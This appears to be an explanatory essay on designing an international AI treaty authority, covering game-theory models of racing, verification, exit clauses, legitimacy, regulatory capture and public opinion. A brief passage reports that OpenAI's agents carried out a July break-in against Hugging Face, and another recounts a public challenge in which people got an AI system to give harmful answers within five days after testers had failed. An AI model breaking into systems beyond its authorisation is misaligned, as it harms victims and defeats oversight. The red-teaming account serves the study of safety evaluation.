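Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen. According to Frudd, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA reports that at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he means an understanding between two governments, with no outside body above them.

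Nothing the two governments have announced limits a training run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Cold War precedent suggests that a treaty could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first limits on nuclear missiles until 1972.

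### When two rivals would both hold back

A simple model with invented numbers shows why two states might race to build the most powerful AI even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each state can either race or hold back. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lasting lead and each wastes 2 points. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100 points. The chance of that is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do.

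| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: -15, B: 5 |
| A races | A: 5, B: -15 | A: -12, B: -12 |

If A races alone, for example, it gains 10 points and loses an expected 5 (5% of 100), which leaves 5. If B holds back, A does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 0. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it gets -12 instead of -15. The same is true for B, so both race and get -12, when both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

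The result changes if the governments think racing is more dangerous.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | Racing alone | Restraining while the other races | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 5 | -15 | -12 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 15% / 20% | -5 | -25 | -22 | Do the same as the other |
| 20% / 30% | -10 | -30 | -32 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

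Mutual restraint is stable when neither state can gain by breaking it alone. In this model, that requires:

pD > V

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if one state races, D the loss from that catastrophe, and V the value of the lead. If D is 100 and V is 10, restraint is stable when p is above 10%.

In the middle row, each government prefers restraint if the other also holds back, so the problem is trust. Let x be the chance that the other state is secretly racing. Restraint then has an expected payoff of -25x, and racing has one of -5 - 17x, so restraint is better as long as x is below 62.5%. Inspectors would only have to convince each government that the chance of cheating is below that threshold, not prove that its rival is honest.

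Verification can also help in the top row, where governments think the danger is small. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up. The cheat then ends up at -12 instead of 5, so it gains nothing by cheating if:

5(1 - d) < 12d

This is true when d is above about 29%. The threat that the rival will start racing again deters as a penalty would, without any sanctions. But neither this threat nor sanctions would do much to deter a government that expected a decisive lead.

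Trump's public statements describe a large prize and a small danger. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after Shenzhen, and he has called the technology "almost completely good". A single government with that view can prevent restraint. If the United States is in the top row and China in the middle one, the United States races unless verification is good, and China then races too because it prefers -22 to -25. A shared test that convinced both governments of the danger would therefore help more than a cleverly drafted treaty.

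The model leaves out a great deal. A company may race against its own government's wishes, a third country may catch up while the two leaders hold back, and governments can change their minds many times. The model also assumes that both states start from equal positions, which they don't.

### Benefits, and access to compute

Suppose a freeze is worth 6 points to the leader, which keeps its lead, and -6 to the follower. In the middle row of the table, the follower would then get -6 from mutual restraint and -5 from racing alone, so it would race. A benefit worth more than 1 point would keep it in the freeze. Shared benefits can therefore change a close decision, but they can't persuade a government that expects to gain enormously from racing.

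For most countries, the obvious benefit of joining is computing power. An authority could give members access to large data centres for permitted uses such as medical research, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear medicine. Members might worry that whoever owned the data centres would cut them off in a dispute. The authority could reduce that risk by putting the computers in several countries and guaranteeing each member a share.

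The United States is already offering countries an alternative to a treaty. At the Delhi summit, its delegation rejected global governance and offered American AI exports, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that can buy good AI from American companies without accepting inspectors has less reason to join a treaty to get it.

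### Security guarantees

A government that fears a stronger neighbour might give up advanced AI if an ally promised to protect it. This has worked with nuclear weapons. South Korea abandoned a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, when the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance, and has relied on American protection since.

Ukraine had a much worse experience. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. Any government that considers giving up a powerful technology in return for a promise will remember this. Guarantees also can't solve the main problem, because no third country is strong enough to protect the United States and China from each other.

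### Waiting for both leaders

Neither of the leading states, the United States and China, wants to restrain itself first. A treaty can solve this with an entry-into-force clause, under which no obligations begin until both have ratified it. Each could then join without risking the worst result in the table, where it restrains itself while the other races.

But if a treaty can't take effect until particular countries join, each of them has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it. After 30 years, it is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. An AI treaty that required only those two states to join would have a better chance, but they are the hardest to persuade.

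The Chemical Weapons Convention was set to take effect after any 65 countries ratified it, so no single country could block it. The United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the convention took effect, partly because latecomers would have missed the chance to help set up the new organisation. Negotiators could combine the two methods. The parts of a treaty that help everyone, such as incident reports and chip registers, could begin once enough countries had joined, and the cap on training could wait for the United States and China.

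### A way out

States are more willing to join a treaty if they can leave it. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are, but nobody else has to agree with the explanation.

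North Korea exposed the weakness of this clause. It suspended its first withdrawal in 1993 with one day of notice left, and when it resumed the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It also kept the nuclear equipment and experience it had gained as a member.

An exit clause would still be valuable in an AI treaty. A government that doubts the danger risks less by signing if it can leave when the evidence supports its doubts. Requiring notice also gives the other members a warning, like an inspector's, that a race may be about to start. Three months' notice is too short, since a frontier training run can take about as long. The treaty could add a condition like MIRI's, that a departing state must first give up or disable its large AI computers. The countries with the most chips would probably resist that condition most, because they would lose the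 most by leaving.

### Middle powers and market access

Countries without frontier laboratories can still influence developers, few of whom would want to lose customers there. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to make market access depend on safety tests and audits, pool money for safety research, share testing facilities, and agree on red lines in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS. More than 30 leaders have already backed the call for an international AI institution, so a club would start with some support.

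President Macron has suggested a similar condition, that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, which are now voluntary, before they get access to markets. The signatory governments would have to write this condition into their own laws and check whether companies were following the principles.

Trade pressure has helped bring the United States into a treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members after three years. American chemical companies stood to lose exports, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. AI companies might do the same if staying outside a treaty meant losing access to markets in Europe, India and Japan.

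The US government could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, he said, discriminated against American technology companies. Middle powers depend on those chips, and some also depend on American troops. A club would have to be large enough that the United States could not pressure its members into leaving one at a time, and France and Germany would have to stay in it when American tariffs hit their exporters.

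The size of the market also limits what a club can demand. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, a quarter of it in the club's countries. It would spend $1 billion a year on tests and audits to keep $15 billion in sales. But if the club ordered it to abandon a model expected to bring in an extra $40 billion a year elsewhere, the developer would lose less by leaving those countries. Middle powers could probably use their markets to get testing, audits and incident reports from American companies, but not to stop the most valuable training runs.

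## Legitimacy: who would authorise and check the authority

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries signed a treaty creating an authority, which then ordered a laboratory to stop an AI project. The order would be legally valid if the authority had followed the treaty, but the laboratory's staff could still question the authority's legitimacy, meaning its right to rule them.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), a standard work on the subject. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalise those who break them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An AI authority could have either kind of legitimacy without the other.

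Legitimacy would help an authority without police, because governments and engineers would have to obey some orders they thought mistaken, as footballers accept a referee's bad decision. It would give them what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, which doesn't depend on whether the particular order is good. If nobody accepted such a reason, people would argue again about how dangerous AI is every time the authority ordered a project to stop.

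### Standards for a global institution

Buchanan and Keohane judge the legitimacy of an international body by a combination of standards. They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and can't pass on a right to rule that they don't have. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a small democracy may have no real choice about joining, and democracies tend to ignore the interests of foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane don't require a world democracy either, because it would need a worldwide public debate and free media that don't exist.

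| Standard | What it requires | What it would mean for stop orders |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect rights continue to agree to the institution | Democracies join, and renew their consent from time to time |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution doesn't persist in violating basic human rights | The authority doesn't endanger lives or punish people without a fair hearing |
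| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better | The authority stops projects that national regulators would miss or allow |
| Integrity | The institution follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals | The authority treats an American laboratory like an Indian one |
| Accountability | Outsiders can judge the institution, penalise its failures and challenge its standards | The authority publishes its reasons and answers critics |

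The more of the standards about morality, benefit and integrity an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though it can sometimes fall short on one if the alternative is bad enough. People could therefore disagree widely about which faults to excuse in the authority, depending on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Someone who expects it to kill everyone could excuse almost any fault.

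The standard doesn't require every democracy to consent. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, a democracy's opposition doesn't discredit a body meant to restrain unjust wars if that democracy is waging one. Supporters of an AI authority could say the same about a democracy whose laboratories endanger everyone else, but they would be assuming that the laboratories are dangerous, which the democracy would deny. MIRI's proposed agreement would have more trouble meeting the standard, because at first its council would include only the United States and China, which is a one-party state. Any other democracy that joined would initially have no vote on the council.

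The authority would find it hard to maintain its integrity when dealing with powerful members. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Giving the leading AI states a veto would make the same favouritism part of the treaty.

On comparative benefit, Huw Roberts and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024) for strengthening and coordinating existing institutions, because rivalry between states and disagreement about priorities make an ambitious new one unrealistic. This is convincing for research and common standards, but it doesn't help much with stop orders, since no existing institution could issue one to an American or Chinese laboratory against its government's wishes.

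Accountability also depends on who receives the explanations. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. They want institutions to be open enough for journalists, scholars and campaigners to criticise them, and compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. An AI authority would sometimes need secrecy, but it could publish its reasons without the dangerous details and let outsiders with security clearance check the rest.

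In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy. One limitation matters especially for AI, which is that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization. These bodies generally don't use coercion, so the standard sets a lower bar than philosophers usually set for states. An AI authority that could order a laboratory to close, and back the order with sanctions, would act more like a state and should meet a higher bar.

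### Citizens can't vote it out

The authority's director would never face an election. A country could threaten to leave the treaty, but that would be a clumsy way to punish a single bad decision.

Democracies already give some power to people whom voters can't remove. The president of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term, and changing the treaty that protects the bank's independence would take the agreement of every EU country. The public can at least judge the bank by what happens to prices. The director of an AI authority who stopped a model before it did any harm would have much less to show, because the public couldn't see what the model would have done.

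Voters don't control the people who now make decisions about dangerous AI projects. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Arab News reports. In most countries, an unelected authority would take over decisions that foreign companies make now, so voters would lose little. Americans have more to lose, because Congress could regulate the laboratories itself.

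The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that discussions of AI governance focus on good results and neglect fair procedures. In their view, legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, which much of today's global AI governance lacks. The treaty drafts likewise contain detailed rules for chips but very little about how ordinary citizens could influence the authority.

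National parliaments could give the public some influence over the authority. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution, and parliaments could vote on whether to do so. Parliamentary committees could also question the authority's director, as members of the European Parliament question the president of the European Central Bank every quarter. But Buchanan and Keohane admit that the public's influence can become nominal as the chain from voter to official grows longer.

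### Countries without a frontier laboratory

In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly, up from five four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in those rules. He and the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI to their countries' minerals. AI infrastructure depends partly on such minerals, so these countries have something to bargain with.

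The choice of speakers for the Security Council's meeting on 23 September became part of this argument. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that a French official had announced four briefers: Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complained that apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, and nobody from civil society or the Global South. She pointed out that the Council could have invited the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, who leads the UN's scientific panel with Bengio.

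The exception for member states is important because Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, spoke at the session and objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not adequately helped shape, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. A source told Reuters that the organisers had invited the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as American firms, to make statements, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times saw this as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role.

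The complaint about companies is stronger. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* and CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* list the briefers at two earlier meetings.

| Meeting | Briefers | Company heads or founders |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Zeng Yi | 1 of 3 |
| September 2025 | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | 0 of 3 |
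| September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | 3 of 4 |

The Council had a reasonable case for hearing from OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the July break-in, and from Hugging Face, the victim. But briefers only inform the Council, and an authority that chose its decision-makers the same way would have a much more serious problem.

Poorer countries also differ in what they want from AI rules. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". A seat for "the Global South" could therefore go to a government that many of the others disagree with.

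Giving every state one vote would solve that problem but underrepresent people in large countries. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people and would have 2 votes out of 193, about 1%. Alternatively, all members could vote on the rules, the budget and the list of dangers, while a small panel applied the rules to particular projects. A country like Barbados would then help decide what counts as too dangerous, although it might never judge a case.

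States would also have to decide who would represent them. According to the IPS Journal article, the Basel Committee on bank regulation works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the article says those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. A poor country might have to send a diplomat with no technical staff, so the authority should pay for training and advisers to help such countries cast informed votes.

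### Companies that supply the expertise

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of large AI companies "pleaded" with the UN to set controls on their own technology. They may be sincere, but they could use their expertise to steer officials towards rules that suit them. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

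Aircraft safety shows how this can happen without bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement.

An AI authority would be tempted to go easy on the companies it regulates. It could ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies, make them wait before taking jobs there, and publish a record of their meetings with developers. None of this would help if the authority couldn't afford good engineers. Rivalry between states may be the best protection, since American and Chinese inspectors have little reason to go easy on each other's companies.

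Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The risk that companies would capture an authority is a reason to take his point seriously, but it isn't a reason to have no authority. Without one, the companies would openly make the decisions they would otherwise influence.

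### A remit that spreads

People who accept an authority that can stop the most dangerous training runs may worry that its powers would expand. It could start with the risk of biological weapons and later take on job losses, biased software or political lies that chatbots spread.

The Financial Action Task Force's remit has grown since governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. They added terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Each addition was sensible, but some governments used the rules as an excuse to restrict charities and campaign groups. The task force began to study the problem in 2021.

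Pressure to expand an AI authority's remit would often come from people with good intentions. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2021 the UN human rights office recommended moratoriums on selling and using AI that poses a high risk to human rights. The former OECD official wants evaluations of frontier models to cover AI's effects on people, including inequality and young people's mental health. These subjects are serious, but governments disagree about them far more than about plagues. An authority that could stop a model for worsening inequality could find a reason to stop nearly any model.

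A treaty could limit this by letting the authority quickly adjust technical numbers, such as the amount of compute that triggers a review, but requiring every member to ratify any addition to the list of dangers. The treaty could also explicitly bar the authority from ever stopping a model because of the opinions it expresses.

Ordinary software is harder to protect permanently from the authority's control. A compute threshold exempts it today because it needs no training run. But as training becomes more efficient, the authority will have to lower the threshold or accept that it misses a growing number of dangerous projects. MIRI's proposed restrictions on publishing and teaching show how far controls could extend beyond large training runs.

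### Could it become a tyranny?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for very strong global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing new technology to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning that it would almost certainly destroy civilisation under today's conditions. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from simple materials, because among billions of people somebody would use it.

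Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball could require much stronger policing and effective global government. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, so that officers could step in as soon as someone began building a weapon. He acknowledges that this sounds sinister and that such a system could support a despot. He claims only that the alternative may be worse if the urn contains a black ball of this kind.

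Critics object that a world government could itself be a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that freer and richer countries weakened past dictatorships by giving their people a point of comparison and somewhere to flee. A tyrannical world government would have no such rivals and might last for centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom, added that a single world government could make one mistake that is fatal for everyone, whereas separate states can make different choices and some may survive.

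Policing frontier AI doesn't yet require cameras on everyone, as in Bostrom's scenario, because a training run with thousands of chips takes place in a large building. Inspectors can watch the building and leave everyone else alone. This argument gets weaker if dangerous training becomes possible on a few chips, and an authority that promised to prevent it anyway might have to search homes and offices. It would be better for the treaty to state that some training will eventually escape control than to promise enforcement that only a police state could deliver.

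A body that can only stop projects is also safer than one that builds the strongest AI itself, like the single permitted developer in some designs. A corrupt director of a stopping authority would have inspectors and legal orders, whereas a corrupt director of a joint laboratory might have the most capable system in the world. Finke warns that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any one of the states that created it. Xinhua reports that Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats when he addressed the Security Council. A joint laboratory could remove the race between companies but make this threat worse.

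An authority that can stop projects could still determine which laboratory wins. If five laboratories are racing and the authority halts four, the fifth has a monopoly. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected in New York to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Of the concerns this objection raises, a treaty's drafters should take selective orders most seriously.

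In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that the most powerful AI chips should need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. One set of signatures would cover all the chips, so the bodies could stop everyone or no one, and a director could not use the power to help a friend or punish an enemy. However, the scheme could stop a single reckless laboratory only if members were willing to halt everyone else as well, and governments would probably exempt their own armies.

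Wrongly stopping a project also usually does less permanent damage than wrongly allowing it to continue. A laboratory can resume a training run after a mistaken order, but a dangerous model may be impossible to recall. The delay could still lead to deaths if the model would have helped to find a medicine, and a decades-long ban would be hard to call reversible for the people who died during it.

### What the public thinks

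Several surveys have found majority support for strict limits on AI. Their questions differ a great deal, and only one of the questions below is about an international agency.

Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 about pausing some large-scale AI research. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed people arguments for and against an agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them, then asked their views. YouGov surveyed Britons in January 2025 for Control AI, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, published an American survey in October 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a much larger international survey in late 2024 and early 2025.

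| Survey | Where, and how many people | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss | United States, 2,444 | Pausing some large-scale AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| University of Maryland | United States, more than 3,000 | Working to create an international agency | About three quarters for |
| YouGov | Britain, 2,344 | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% for |
| Future of Life Institute | United States, 2,000 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe |
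| Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries, more than 48,000 | Whether AI needs international laws | About three quarters said yes |

These are large samples. If YouGov's respondents had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on its 60% would be:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,344) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

So chance alone can't explain the majority, but the wording could explain part of it. Few people would object to making a dangerous technology safe first, and none of these questions mentioned that foreign officials might close a laboratory in the respondent's own town. Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain but calls the data sparse in most other countries. The 47-country survey doesn't supply that data, because somebody can want international laws without wanting a cap on development.

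All five surveys were also finished before the break-in of July 2026, which could have made people more worried.

At best, surveys measure legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is whether people believe an authority has a right to rule. They can't show that it would actually have that right, since a popular law can still be unjust. They can show that voters might not punish a politician for supporting an authority, which is useful when leaders claim that their voters would never accept one. But they don't show whether people would still approve after an order took away their job or a product they used every day.

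### Safeguards and an end date

Each of the usual safeguards deals with a particular kind of abuse, and each has a weakness.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow remit | Orders about jobs, speech or ordinary software | Members keep adding dangers |
| Split powers | The same officials investigating, judging and punishing | Each body waits for another to act |
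| Independent court | Orders that break the treaty | Judges defer to secret evidence |
| Published reasons | Favouritism and careless decisions | The authority removes too much as secret |
| Fixed terms | A director who can't be replaced, or who obeys whoever can reappoint him | Members choose a loyal successor |
| End date | Emergency powers that become permanent | The limits lapse while the danger remains |

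The most valuable safeguards are a narrow remit and split powers, because they limit what a bad director can do before anyone complains. Court review and published reasons mostly help after the director has acted. The European Central Bank's single eight-year term is a better model than the four-year term MIRI proposes, since a director who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the members.

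An end date is the hardest part to design. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions that would show its job was done. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, and some also have a time limit. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, was extended once for five more, and has now expired.

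Ending a ban on a fixed date is easy to check, but the date wouldn't depend on whether AI had become safe. Finke adds that developers who expected the ban to end would spend the last months preparing to race. If the ban instead ended after a period without serious incidents, somebody who wanted to keep it could cause one on purpose. A safety test could also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

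Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit on AI development. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The members would then have to agree on the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He would also raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it at once.

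It is essential to lift the limit in steps, because lifting it in a single day could release seven years of progress at once. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3^7, or 2,187, over the seven years of the ban. A training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the ban could then achieve as much as one of about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. Restrictions on research would reduce this jump in ability.

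Finke is right to leave the final decision to the members, because the new organisation would have a reason to keep finding dangers if its survival depended on them. But his plan depends heavily on what happens when the members disagree. If the cap lapsed by default, one government that wanted to race could end it by refusing every proposal. A country that benefited from the cap could use the same tactic to preserve it if it continued by default. A possible compromise is to let the cap continue for the two extra years and then expire unless a large majority renews it. Inspections and incident reports would continue either way.

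Regular renewal would also help countries without AI laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons thereby gave up their best chance to demand faster disarmament in return for staying. If an AI treaty needed the votes of countries without laboratories every five or seven years, they could ask each time whether the leading states had given them the promised computing power and say in the rules.
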